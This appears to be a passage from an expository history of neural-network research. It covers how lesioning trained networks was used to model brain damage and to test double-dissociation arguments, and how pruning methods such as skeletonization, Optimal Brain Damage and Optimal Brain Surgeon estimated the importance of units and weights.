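mixed errors. For 100 errors of each pure type, this comes to 22 + 56 = 78. Hinton and Shallice found more mixed errors than the formula predicts for all types of lesion except removing the connections from intermediate to semantic units. In the top row of the table, coincidence would account for about 20 of the 36.5 percentage points.

A damaged network could still carry information about a word's category when it gave no response. When Hinton and Shallice removed all the connections from the semantic to the clean-up units, the network responded correctly 40% of the time and otherwise gave no response. In 91.7% of the cases with no response, the semantic pattern was still closest to the correct category, compared with 20% expected by chance. Similarly, some patients can tell what category a word belongs to without being able to identify the word.

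### Why one lesion produces several kinds of error

Hinton and Shallice explained the errors by the shape of the basins. CAT and COT have similar letters, so their first semantic patterns tend to be similar, although their final patterns have to be quite different. The network can solve this with large basins that lie close together, as long as each word's first pattern falls on the right side of the boundary. Damage to the clean-up system moves the boundaries, so an unchanged first pattern for CAT may end up at "cot". This is how damage near the output can cause a visual error. Semantic errors occur because words with similar meanings also have attractors near each other.

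This explanation concerns a property of the whole network, so it would be hard to confirm by lesioning one network more thoroughly. Plaut and Shallice instead trained and lesioned five networks that differed in the number of units, the density of connections and the location of the clean-up loop. All three kinds of error appeared in every network, except at some sites where lesions caused very few errors. The excess of mixed errors, however, was missing in two of the new networks. Their explanation, which they call somewhat speculative, is that these two networks handled visual and semantic similarity at separate stages.

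The designs also allowed a test of the attractors themselves. Two of the networks had about the same number of connections, but one spread them thinly over many units while the other had fewer units and connected them completely. Full connection gives stronger attractors because a clean-up unit can then combine any set of features, for instance inferring "living" from "green" and "found-woods" together. When Plaut and Shallice damaged the connections from the letter units at a severity of 0.3 (the proportion affected), the results were:

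| Network | Correct | Wrong word | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse connections, weaker attractors | 21.9% | 11.8% | 66.3% |
| Full connections, stronger attractors | 38.1% | 31.5% | 30.4% |

Stronger attractors increased both correct responses and errors. That makes sense if attractors complete whatever damaged pattern reaches them, whether or not it leads to the right word. If so, a lesion after the last attractor should cause mostly omissions, because nothing remains to clean up the result. In a network with its clean-up loop before the semantic units, damage to the later connections left 14.1% of responses correct and produced almost no wrong words. This is better evidence for the explanation than the resemblance to patients, because the explanation predicted how the errors would change with the network's design.

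Plaut and Shallice then removed some of the original study's shortcuts. They replaced the cosine rule with a second network that turned the semantic pattern into a pronunciation, and obtained the same combination of errors. A different training procedure made no qualitative difference either. Single lesions also produced two-step errors, like that of a patient who read SYMPATHY as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony".

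In another extension, they trained a network on concrete and abstract words and gave the concrete words more semantic features. Damage to the direct route from letters to meaning affected abstract words more, as in most patients with deep dyslexia. Severe damage to the clean-up route affected concrete words more, as in one unusual patient, CAV. The difference arose because abstract words had few features, so they made little use of the clean-up units and relied on the direct route.

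So the lesions told the researchers something about what parts of the network did, but only at the level of whole pathways. Hinton and Shallice removed units or connections at random and averaged over many lesions, which would hide the contribution of any particular unit. This was reasonable for their purpose, since a stroke does not remove one chosen cell and no unit in the model corresponded to a known cell. They measured the mix of errors the network made, as neuropsychologists already did with patients. Scientific American's *Simulating Brain Damage* (1993) presented the work to general readers as a damaged network whose reading errors were strikingly like those of people with brain damage.

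The effect of a lesion in a single network can be misleading. After Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the semantic units, their network still got 75% of the food words right, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. A patient with this pattern might seem to have a separate store of knowledge about food. The effect did not appear when they made the same lesion in a second network that differed only in its random starting weights.

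The mix of errors also doesn't prove that a network has a lesion. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition*, a later study of people and networks, found that a recurrent network of this kind makes both visual and semantic errors when its input is degraded, even though its connections are intact. People without brain damage also make both kinds of error with degraded words.

### Whether the kind of damage matters

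By the 1990s the method had become a standard one in cognitive psychology. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, describe its usual steps: train a network on a human task, damage it, compare its behaviour with that of patients, and draw conclusions for a theory of cognition. Their survey covers models of language disorders, Alzheimer's disease, failures to recognise objects and trouble with everyday sequences of actions. They identify five ways of inflicting the damage:

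- Cut a random share of the connections by setting their weights to zero.
- Add random noise to the weights.
- Remove units by setting all their outgoing weights to zero.
- Add random noise to the activations.
- Multiply all the weights by the same number between 0 and 1.

All but the last are random, so two lesions of the same severity can have different effects. Researchers therefore have to repeat each lesion many times and report the average effect.

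Many researchers used only one kind of damage and assumed that the others would give the same result. Plaut and Shallice had provided some support for this by finding equivalent deficits after cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to weights. But in 2007 Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues argued that different kinds of damage to one network could represent different diseases. In their model of knowledge about objects, cutting connections impaired the naming of animals and artefacts alike, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more.

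Guest and colleagues reproduced this result with one set of training examples. When they used another set, taken from earlier work on the same model, cutting connections impaired the naming of artefacts more than the naming of animals. They traced the difference to statistical properties of the examples, including how many features the animals and artefacts had on average. In a second model, which simulated routine sequences of actions, every kind of damage except scaling the weights had much the same effect.

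## What can be concluded from the effect of a lesion?

When a patient performs one task much better than another, neuropsychologists call it a *single dissociation*. Bullinaria gives the example of KT, who could read all regular words and non-words but only 47% of irregular words. "Tint" is regular, "pint" is irregular, and "wint" is a non-word, which a reader can pronounce only by rule or by analogy. On its own, KT's result doesn't reveal much about how reading works, because irregular words may just be harder, in which case any damage would affect them first.

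Another patient, WB, had the opposite problem and could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest non-words. The two patients form a double dissociation, which a single scale of difficulty can't explain. The natural explanation is that people have separate *modules* for looking up whole words and for applying pronunciation rules, and that KT had damage to the first and WB to the second.

Neuropsychologists have drawn similar conclusions about memory, vision and arithmetic. But Bullinaria and Chater (1993) point out in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* that even where modules exist, a double dissociation reveals little about them. For example, long-term and short-term memory could share a huge number of modules and differ in only two.

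In *Double Dissociation*, Davies describes the argument for modules as an inference to the best of several possible explanations. Its strength therefore depends on the rival explanations, one of which requires only two curves.

### Two tasks that share one resource

Suppose two tasks depend on the same pool of nerve cells, but in different ways. These scores are invented:

| Share of cells lost | Score on task A | Score on task B |
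|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 75% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 25% | 5% |

As cells are lost, performance on task A declines steadily, while performance on task B holds up well at first and then collapses. A patient who has lost a quarter of the cells scores 20 points higher on B than on A, and one who has lost three quarters scores 20 points higher on A than on B. This double dissociation without modules is called a *resource artefact*.

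Comparing two patients on both tasks can test whether the tasks share a single resource. If they do, and losing more of it never improves a score, the patient with less damage must do at least as well as the other on both tasks. KT did far better than WB on non-words, but WB almost certainly did better than KT on irregular words, so a single shared resource doesn't explain their scores.

Resource artefacts are easy to produce in a network. In *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, Bullinaria trained a network on regular and irregular items, presenting some 20 times as often as others. Light damage affected the frequent irregular items less than the rare regular ones, and heavier damage reversed the order.

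### Double dissociations in small and large networks

It was still unclear after Wood's work on a small associative memory whether a network without modules can produce a double dissociation. In 1988 the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice pointed out that nobody had yet produced a strong double dissociation with two lesions in a properly distributed network.

Bullinaria and Chater took up the question with a network of eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs. For most inputs, the network had to copy the input to the output. But if the first four digits were all 1 or all 0, it also had to flip the last three, so that 11110010 became 11110101. This gave 224 inputs that followed the main rule and 32 that followed the sub-rule. Both tasks used the same hidden layer, and nobody had divided it into modules. These are some of the strongest dissociations the researchers found in a typical network:

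| Damage | Errors on main rule | Errors on sub-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scale all weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cut one connection from an input | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cut a different connection from an input | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows show a double dissociation produced by cutting one connection at a time. Bullinaria and Chater concluded that a few units and connections had a large influence on the output without performing any identifiable function on their own. Someone who knew only the error rates might conclude that the network had one part for the rule and another for the sub-rule.

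They also found dissociations in untrained networks with random weights. Of 10,000 trials, 85 showed a difference between rule and sub-rule errors that chance should have produced in only one. With a different rule, they found far fewer dissociations than chance would predict. Presumably the statistical test assumed that errors were independent, but errors on similar inputs tend to occur together. So a very small p-value didn't show that the network had specialised parts.

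Testing many lesions can also produce misleading double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are just the tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions affect two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 23 will leave the first task's score more than 20 points higher, and another 23 the second's. Neuropsychology may be selecting such extreme cases too, since, as Bullinaria notes, the best-known patients are the ones with the clearest dissociations.

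In 1995 Bullinaria and Chater published a fuller study with larger networks. As they added hidden units, the double dissociations turned into single ones, in which the regular items always survived better than the irregular ones. They got very similar results whether they removed hidden units, cut connections, scaled the weights or added noise to the weights.

Bullinaria traces the direction of this effect to training. In his reading network, further training on "dint" reduced the error on "tint", because both words need similar changes to the weights. Training on "pint" increased the error, and training on "comb" made little difference. Training on one regular item therefore tends to reduce the error on others, and the network learns regular items sooner. By the end of training, their output units receive total inputs well past the level needed for a correct answer. Damage to the network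 tends to push these totals towards zero or move them at random, and in both cases the items closest to that level usually fail first.

When a network trained on all kinds of words is damaged, it loses the irregular ones first and usually mispronounces them by following the rule, as patients like KT do, so KT can be explained without a separate module for irregular words. But Bullinaria's models with a single route from spelling to sound did not reproduce WB's pattern. Chater also says that patients like WB are a challenge for some network models, even though he rejects double dissociation as a general method for uncovering cognitive structure. If they are right, the evidence against a single route comes from WB alone, and adding KT to form a double dissociation contributes little.

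### Two apparent counterexamples

Marchman's 1993 model of the English past tense seemed to contradict the 1995 result. The network had 45 input units, 45 hidden units and 60 output units, and learned to turn verb stems into past-tense forms. When Marchman damaged it, its performance fell more on regular verbs than on irregular ones.

Bullinaria replies that Marchman presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. This seems reasonable, since irregular verbs are more common in English, but frequent items also get more weight changes in their favour, so the network learns them sooner and loses them later. In his own network, a frequency ratio of 20 was enough to outweigh regularity. On this account, Marchman's result is correct but due to frequency. The lesions showed which verbs were fragile, but explaining why required changing the training data.

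The other counterexample was Plaut's 1995 paper on double dissociation "without modularity". It examined the reading network that relied more on its direct route for abstract words and more on its clean-up route for concrete ones. The corresponding patients were CAV, who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and PW, who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is about whether to call the two damaged places modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defines a module as innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information, while the psychologist Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these. Bullinaria suggests it might be better to avoid the word.

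The 
words used to describe a lesion's effect influence what people will infer about the network. It would be correct to conclude from Plaut's lesions that the network had two pathways and that abstract and concrete words relied on them to different degrees. It would be wrong to conclude that the network had a separate store for each kind of word, since both kinds used both pathways.

Bullinaria later found a counterexample of his own. He trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, varying the relative frequency of the irregular items. When these appeared around 30 times as often as the regular ones, light damage mostly affected regular items and heavy damage mostly affected irregular ones. Because removing hidden units and cutting connections reduced performance at different rates, he could also choose an amount of each that produced a full crossover, in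 which each damaged network outperformed the other on one kind of item. The crossover occurred in a fully distributed network and is not a simple resource artefact.

So the 1995 conclusion holds only when researchers control for frequency and similar factors. The new result looks contrived because it required two kinds of damage and a careful balance between frequency and regularity. Bullinaria argues that this balance may occur naturally in language, because irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often.

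### How the kind of lesion changes the result

Small (1991), in *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*, complained that researchers carefully made their networks resemble the brain but then damaged them in unrealistic ways. A stroke usually causes a *focal* lesion, which destroys nearly everything in one area. Alzheimer's disease causes *diffuse* lesions, which affect many scattered cells or connections. Yet one model of aphasia, a language disorder that typically follows a stroke, simulated the damage by adding noise to the connections. Removing hidden units, as Hinton and Shallice did, also counts as focal only if the units are next to each other.

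Small divided the design of a lesion into separate choices. The researcher first decides whether to damage units, weights or activation functions, which turn a unit's total input into its activation. The researcher then selects which of them to damage, by location or by value (for example, all the negative weights), and whether to delete them, weaken or strengthen them, add noise, or reset them to an earlier value. Small suggested that the most arbitrary-sounding choice of location, such as the bottom left corner of a network diagram, might be the most realistic, because strokes follow the layout of blood vessels.

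Small lesioned a network that identified an object and located it in an image, using separate "what" and "where" parts that shared only their inputs. Focal lesions mostly impaired the task of the part they hit, so inferring a part's function from the task its damage impaired gave the right answer. But diffuse lesions, spread over the whole network, also had selective effects, impairing object recognition more than location. Alzheimer's patients similarly tend to have trouble recognising objects before they have trouble locating them. Small concluded that such a pattern need not mean that the disease targets a particular area, since diffuse damage can affect one task more than another.

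Different kinds of damage can affect the same output unit differently. Suppose four hidden units contribute 3, 2, −2 and 1 to an output unit's total input, and the answer is correct if the total is above 2.2. The undamaged total is 4. Halving all the output unit's incoming weights reduces the total to 2, which is too low. Removing two of the four hidden units also leaves 2 on average, but the actual total ranges from −1 to 5 depending on which two are removed, and in three of the six cases the answer is still correct. Adding random noise to the weights leaves the average total at 4 but makes individual totals vary around it.

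When there are many small contributions, it matters much less which ones a random lesion removes, and removing half of the units at random has nearly the same effect as halving the weights. Bullinaria therefore recommends scaling the weights as a smooth substitute for removal in networks too small to lesion reliably. This advice needs some caution, because scaling was the one kind of damage that behaved differently in Guest and colleagues' model of routine actions. That model was a recurrent network, while Bullinaria's argument concerns networks that process an input in one pass through a single hidden layer.

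Some researchers treat each kind of damage to a network as a model of a particular brain injury. Guest and colleagues cite a language model in which cutting connections represented damage to white matter, the brain's wiring, and adding noise to the weights represented damage to grey matter, which contains most of the cell bodies. Its designers did not check whether their results depended on this assumption.

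Guest and colleagues found that changing the training examples for the model of object knowledge reversed which category was more impaired by damage. They conclude that when two kinds of damage have different effects, the explanation may lie more in regularities in the training examples than in the network itself. A researcher who repeats a lesion with a second method should therefore also repeat it in a network trained on a second set of examples.

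### How size can mislead

Random lesions can fail to reveal modules in a large network. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units that contains two modules of 100 units each. If we remove 20 units at random, the chance of leaving a given module intact is about 0.3%, and if we remove 40, about one in 200,000. Almost all lesions of these sizes damage both modules, so a researcher could easily find no dissociation and wrongly conclude that the modules did not exist. The problem may be less severe in brains, because cells with a common function are often close together and a local injury can damage one group and spare another.

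Small networks cause the opposite error, even with a few spare units. The network with 16 hidden units already had twice as many as it needed. To check whether a network is large enough, Bullinaria divides each hidden unit's contribution to an output by the output's total input. This ratio can exceed one because contributions partly cancel. For example, if two units contribute 9 and −5, the total is 4, and removing the first unit changes it to −5. Many contributions were larger than the total in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in one with 100. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding these artefacts can take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

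Retraining after damage widens the difference between networks with and without spare units. Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining could create, remove or reverse a dissociation in networks without spare units, but always repaired the damage completely in networks that had them.

A network with 16 hidden units is convenient for causal analysis because a researcher can remove each unit in turn and record every error. Without one particular unit, the network fails on half of the sub-rule items. This shows only that a network this small needs that unit to get those items right, not that the unit handles the sub-rule.

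## How did pruning research compute the importance of units automatically?

In the late 1980s, researchers began writing programs that estimated how much each unit in a network contributes. They mainly wanted to make networks smaller by *pruning* them, which means permanently removing units or connections that contribute little.

In *Skeletonization*, a 1988 conference paper, Mozer and Smolensky presented one of the first of these methods, which they also meant to help people understand networks. They complained that all one sees inside a network is "a big pile of goo". They considered the cluster analysis of NETtalk a step forward but wanted to know what individual units contribute.

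### Relevance

Their measure is called *relevance*. For unit i,

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

where E is the network's error over the whole training set. This is an indirect effect with the unit as the mediator, zero as the replacement value and the error as the output measure. The sign is reversed, so a positive relevance means that the network does worse without the unit.

Mozer and Smolensky give several reasons why a simpler measure of importance, the size of a unit's outgoing weights, can mislead. A unit with large weights may hardly matter because its effects on different units cancel. The units it feeds may already be so strongly on or off that the signal from this unit makes no difference, or they may have weak outgoing connections themselves. And if the unit's activation barely changes from one input to the next, a constant could replace it.

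Relevance is also limited because it measures how useful a unit is rather than how much it affects the output. A unit that improves the answer on half the patterns and worsens it equally on the other half has zero relevance, even though it affects the output on every pattern.

Computing relevance this way is also slow, because n units and p patterns require on the order of n × p presentations, or about a million for 100 units and 10,000 patterns. Removing one unit can change the relevance of the others, so a careful pruner would have to repeat the calculation after every removal.

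### Estimating relevance with a derivative

Mozer and Smolensky therefore looked for an approximation, which they derived as follows:

1. Multiply the activation oᵢ of each unit by a coefficient αᵢ before passing it on. The next unit then has the activation oⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢαᵢoᵢ), where f is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function. If αᵢ is 1, unit i behaves normally, and if αᵢ is 0, it has no influence.
2. Rewrite relevance as ρᵢ = E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1).
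3. Consider turning the unit down only slightly, to αᵢ = γ. As γ approaches 1, the ratio (E(αᵢ = γ) − E(αᵢ = 1)) / (γ − 1) approaches the derivative ∂E/∂αᵢ.
4. Assume that the ratio stays about the same all the way down to γ = 0. The denominator is then −1, which gives the estimate ρ̂ᵢ = −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1.

A single backward pass gives the derivative ∂E/∂αᵢ for every unit. The coefficients αᵢ always stay at 1, so they are only notation and the network doesn't need to include them. By the chain rule, ∂E/∂αᵢ is the unit's activation times the slope of the error with respect to that activation. This is the gradient shortcut from the toy network, and attribution patching uses essentially the same formula today.

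The derivative used to estimate a unit's importance fluctuated a lot during training, so the researchers kept a running average. Each new average was 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the latest estimate, so an estimate from ten steps earlier counted for only about 2% of it.

Mozer and Smolensky also adjusted the error measure. They trained the network on the squared error but measured relevance with the linear error, Σ|target − output|. Training moves a network towards a minimum of the squared error, where a tiny change in the weights has no first-order effect. Turning αᵢ down slightly is equivalent to shrinking all the unit's outgoing weights slightly, so at the minimum the derivative of the squared error with respect to αᵢ is zero for every unit, however important. Before training reaches the minimum, the patterns that the network has learned least well dominate an estimate based on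 the squared error. If the target is 1, for example, the slope of the squared error has a magnitude of 0.4 at an output of 0.8 but only 0.1 at 0.95, while the slope of the linear error has the same magnitude at both.

They tested this on a network with four inputs that had to switch its output on if two of them, A and B, were both on, or if all four were off. One of its two hidden units learned the rule about A and B, which by itself gives the right answer for 15 of the 16 input patterns, and the other learned the exception. Over 100 runs, the estimated relevance averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. When relevance was estimated with squared error, the exception unit scored higher than the rule unit, at 0.033 against 0.029, because the network always learned the exception last and so still had a larger error on it.

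### Why the estimate can be far too small

Another test had four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Input A always agreed with the correct answer, so the network needed nothing else, but B and C were also correlated with it. These are averages over 100 runs:

| Input | Correlation with answer | Weight to hidden unit | Estimated relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.15 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.23 | −0.03 |
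| C | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.0 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations, so someone reading them would think that B mattered more than a third as much as A. The relevance estimates correctly single out A. But Mozer and Smolensky also computed the exact relevance of A by removing it, and got 5.36, nearly 12 times the estimate. (It was negligible for the other three inputs.)

*Saturation* can explain a shortfall like this. A sigmoid is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, so once a unit's total input is large, a small change to it has little effect. Suppose a hidden unit with activation h = 1 feeds an output unit whose activation is the sigmoid of 4h, and the target is 1. The output is 0.982. Removing the hidden unit reduces it to 0.5, so the true effect is 0.482. But the slope of the sigmoid at 4 is only 0.0177, and the derivative predicts an effect of 4 × 0.0177,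 or 0.071. Other weights give these results:

| Weight | Actual effect of removing h | Effect predicted by the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.003 |

Beyond a weight of about 1.5, the prediction falls as the actual effect rises.

The derivative can also overestimate the effect of removing a unit. If other units contribute −4 to the same output unit, its total input is 0 and its output is 0.5. Removing h reduces the output to 0.018, which is again an effect of 0.482, but the derivative now predicts an effect of 1.

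For pruning, the order of the estimates matters more than their size. On any single pattern, units that feed the same next unit share its slope, so saturation shrinks all their estimates by the same factor and doesn't change their order. This was the case in the test with four inputs. When units feed different units, saturation can shrink their estimates by different factors, and an important unit can rank near the bottom.

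### Trimming a network

The full procedure, skeletonization, trains the network until every output is within a set margin of its target, removes the unit with the lowest estimated relevance, and repeats. Mozer and Smolensky chose the number of removals in advance. They suggested that a sudden jump in the lowest relevance might show when to stop, but they hadn't yet used this.

In one test, a network had to tell eastbound from westbound trains by seven features. Either of two pairs of features is enough: a long car and a triangular load, or an open car and white wheels. But six of the seven features are partly correlated with direction, so the trained network used nearly all of them. When the procedure trimmed the seven inputs to two, it kept one of the sufficient pairs in all 100 runs. Removing inputs at random would succeed 9.5% of the time, because only two of the 21 possible pairs are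 sufficient. Other trimming procedures that the researchers tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

This impressive result explains more about the trains than about the original network, which relied on many inputs. Retraining after each cut let the remaining inputs compensate for those removed. The trimmed network shows which features are sufficient for the task, which can differ from those the original network used.

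Skeletonization also helped networks learn. In a task where two inputs select which of four others to copy, networks that had four hidden units from the start failed in 17% of runs. Networks that started with eight and were trimmed to four never failed, and needed slightly fewer total passes through the data. On random associations, the failure rate fell from 17% to 8.3%, although the trimmed networks did worse on one of the ten training sets.

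Mozer and Smolensky were somewhat surprised that a network often still performed well enough after losing a hidden unit, even without retraining. They concluded that their networks were not spreading the solution across all the available units. Bruce Segee and Michael Carter later tested whether the relevance measure predicted the effects of damage. According to the textbook *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999), they found that a unit's relevance predicted well how much the error would rise if the unit lost its largest weight. They also found that pruned networks were not significantly more sensitive to damage than unpruned ones, which would be surprising if the extra units had been providing a reserve.

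So by 1988 measurement and selection were both automated, since a program could estimate the importance of every unit and select which ones to remove. The measurement is causal only in a loose sense, because the program estimates what silencing each unit would do but silences only the units it removes. The method did not automate explanation. This hardly matters in the trains example, where the surviving inputs already have names such as "long car", but hidden units don't come with names.

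### From units to weights

Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied the same idea to individual weights in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990). They defined the *saliency* of a weight as the change in the training error when the weight is deleted. They thought it would be too laborious to delete each weight in turn and measure the result, so they also used an approximation, but with second derivatives.

For small changes δuᵢ in the weights, the change in error is

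δE = Σᵢ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight i, hᵢᵢ is the curvature, and hᵢⱼ measures how two weights interact. Le Cun and colleagues made three assumptions to simplify this. Training has reached a minimum, so the slopes are zero. Weights do not interact, so the terms with hᵢⱼ disappear. And the error is close to quadratic, so the higher-order terms disappear too. Deleting weight k means changing it by −uₖ, which leaves

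sₖ = hₖₖuₖ² / 2

A small weight can therefore be more important than a large one. For example, a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 has a saliency of 0.25, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1. A backward pass can compute all the curvatures with about as much computation as the slopes require. Computing the interactions would have been much harder, since the researchers' network had about 2,600 adjustable parameters and so around 6.5 million terms.

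That network read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting parameters in order of saliency increased the error much less than deleting the smallest ones first, and random deletion increased it too much to fit on the same graph. The predicted increase in error matched the actual increase for about the first 800 deletions, or about 30% of the parameters. After that, the ignored terms began to matter. With retraining, the researchers could delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, and get almost the same performance on the training and test examples.

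Le Cun and colleagues also used saliency to study a network, but their aim was to redesign it. They charted the saliency of the 10,000 parameters in an earlier digit recogniser and were surprised to find that several large groups were expendable. They removed the whole second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error on the training examples increased tenfold, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. The choice of output measure therefore determines whether the layer looks important or slightly harmful.

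*A simple procedure for pruning back-propagation trained neural networks* (Karnin, 1990) estimates each weight's importance from two quantities that training already computes: how steeply the error changes with the weight, and how far the weight moves at each step. The method adds up the products of these quantities over training to estimate how much the error fell as the weight moved from its initial value to its final one. It then scales the result to the distance between the final value and zero. This takes almost no extra computation, but all the weights move at once during training, so the total does not isolate the effect of deleting one weight from the finished network.

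### Letting the other weights compensate

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to the assumption that weights do not interact. In every problem they examined, the interactions were strong. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps all the interaction terms. It finds the weight whose deletion would increase the error least if the other weights could adjust, then deletes it and makes the adjustments. If H is the matrix of all the second derivatives, the saliency becomes

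L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

Suppose two weights are both 1, each has a curvature of 2, and their interaction term is 1.8. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a saliency of 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each a saliency of 0.19, because when one is deleted, the other can increase to 1.9 and offset most of the added error.

This is better for pruning, but it answers a different causal question from a lesion study. A lesion study holds the rest of the network fixed and measures how much the network relies on a part. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates how well the network could perform without the part once the remaining weights are adjusted. In the example, the trained network relies heavily on both weights, even though either one is easy to replace.

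On three benchmark problems, the method reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without losing accuracy. Hassibi and Stork also pruned a version of NETtalk from 5,546 weights to 1,560, which reduced its test error. The method needs a lot of memory, since the number of entries in the matrix is the square of the number of weights. Reed and Marks note that a network of 671 weights already needs about 450,000 entries.

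### How good the approximations were

Reed and Marks point out that both second-order methods use a formula meant for small changes, and deleting a weight is not necessarily a small change. In their test of Optimal Brain Damage, low saliencies predicted the increase in error reasonably well at first. After some pruning the predictions got worse, and deleting a low-saliency weight sometimes increased the error more than deleting a high-saliency one.

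Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017), in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, returned to whole units and compared the approximations with the exact calculation. They trained networks of 100 hidden units on a reduced set of handwritten digit images, then removed units without retraining, in the order given by exact removal, a first-order estimate or a second-order estimate. When they ranked the units only once, the error began to rise immediately under all three rankings. The effect of removing a unit from the complete network poorly predicted the effect of removing it after others.

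Ranking the remaining units again after each removal worked much better. With exact removal, Sharma and colleagues could remove almost 60% of the units from a network with one hidden layer, and up to 40% from one with two, without a major loss of performance. The approximations did worse and were inconsistent, although the second-order estimate came close to the exact method on two simpler tasks. The researchers also plotted the error while turning individual units up and down, and the curves were too complicated for a straight line or parabola to fit.

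In a network that had learned the cosine function, several consecutive removals chosen by the second-order method sharply increased the error, but it returned to almost zero after the sixth removal. Sharma and colleagues explain that these units had learned to cancel each other out, so the error rose when only some of them were removed but not when the whole group was. Ranking units individually would not identify such a group, even if the ranking were exact.

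### What happened to the "rules"

Mozer and Smolensky listed three uses for skeletonization: improving generalisation, speeding up learning, and understanding a network in terms of a few "rules" instead of a huge number of parameters. For understanding, they thought one might prefer a simple network that was right 95% of the time to a complex one that was always right. They classed three of their five tests as about understanding.

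Most later work on pruning dropped this aim. *Information Measure Based Skeletonisation*, a 1991 follow-up, lists the benefits as faster learning, lower complexity and better generalisation. When pruning became popular again with much larger networks, the goals were practical. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers and gave storage, computation and energy as examples of what pruning can reduce. They also found that recent researchers had almost completely ignored the early literature apart from Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, and that one group had reintroduced Mozer and Smolensky's measure in 2019. In *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of more than 150 studies, Vadera and Ameen (2021) likewise ask whether networks can be smaller and more efficient without losing accuracy.

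Sharma and colleagues blame the popularity of Optimal Brain Damage and its successors for turning attention from units to weights, and they say Mozer and Smolensky's ideas were largely forgotten. This is a fair description of the mainstream, but some researchers kept pruning networks to interpret them. Hassibi and Stork, for example, mention rule extraction in their abstract. One of their benchmark problems came from logical rules, and they say the pruned network was simple enough for existing methods to recover those rules. They present this as a possible answer to the criticism that neural networks are unintelligible.

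Lu, Setiono and Liu, in *NeuroRule* (a 1995 paper reissued in 2017), took this furthest. They trained a network to sort invented records of people into two groups by a hidden rule about age and salary, with seven irrelevant or redundant attributes included. The network had four hidden units and 386 connections. Their system then worked in four steps:

1. Delete connections with small weights, or small products of weights along a path, and retrain. Stop before accuracy falls below 90%. This left three hidden units and 17 connections.
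2. Group each hidden unit's activations into a few typical values, substitute these for the real activations, and check that the network is still accurate. The three units had three, two and three values, for 18 combinations.
3. Run through the combinations to find which ones put a record in the first group, and through the inputs to find what produces each value.
4. Combine the results into rules about the original attributes.

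The four resulting rules were equivalent to the rule that had generated the data. A standard program that learned rules directly from the examples produced 18.

Step 3 comes close to automated explanation, because it produced statements about what individual hidden units compute, for instance that the second unit takes the value 0 when the salary is below 100,000 and the person is under 40. Step 2 is also an intervention, since it replaces activations and measures the effect. But the system selected connections by the size of their weights rather than by the effect of removing them, so the causal measure and the automated explanation were never part of the same method. The approach also needed each unit to have few connections. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) trained and pruned a small additional network to stand in for each unit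 that still had too many inputs.

Another line of work did combine the two. *Artificial Neural Network Pruning to Extract Knowledge* (Mirkes, 2020) describes methods developed by Alexander Gorban and others, which estimate a unit's importance as the absolute value of its activation times the slope of the error. This is Mozer and Smolensky's estimate without the sign, so a unit that helps on some patterns and hurts on others no longer scores zero. To make a network readable, the procedure repeatedly finds the unit with the most incoming connections and removes the least important of those connections. The aim is two or three inputs per unit, because Mirkes considers a unit with one input easy to interpret and a unit with three already unclear. Interpreting the remaining structure then gives a description in ordinary language. In the worked example, the network predicts the results of US presidential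 elections.

It's doubtful that pruning makes large networks any easier to read. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier with more than 25 million parameters, and counted the units whose activity matched a recognisable concept such as a texture or an object. The count stayed about the same until they had removed around 90% of the weights, when accuracy also began to fall. It never rose, which is evidence against the idea that surplus weights merely obscure a simpler network. Even with 90% of its weights removed, ResNet-50 has about 2.5 million left, compared with 17 in the NeuroRule example.

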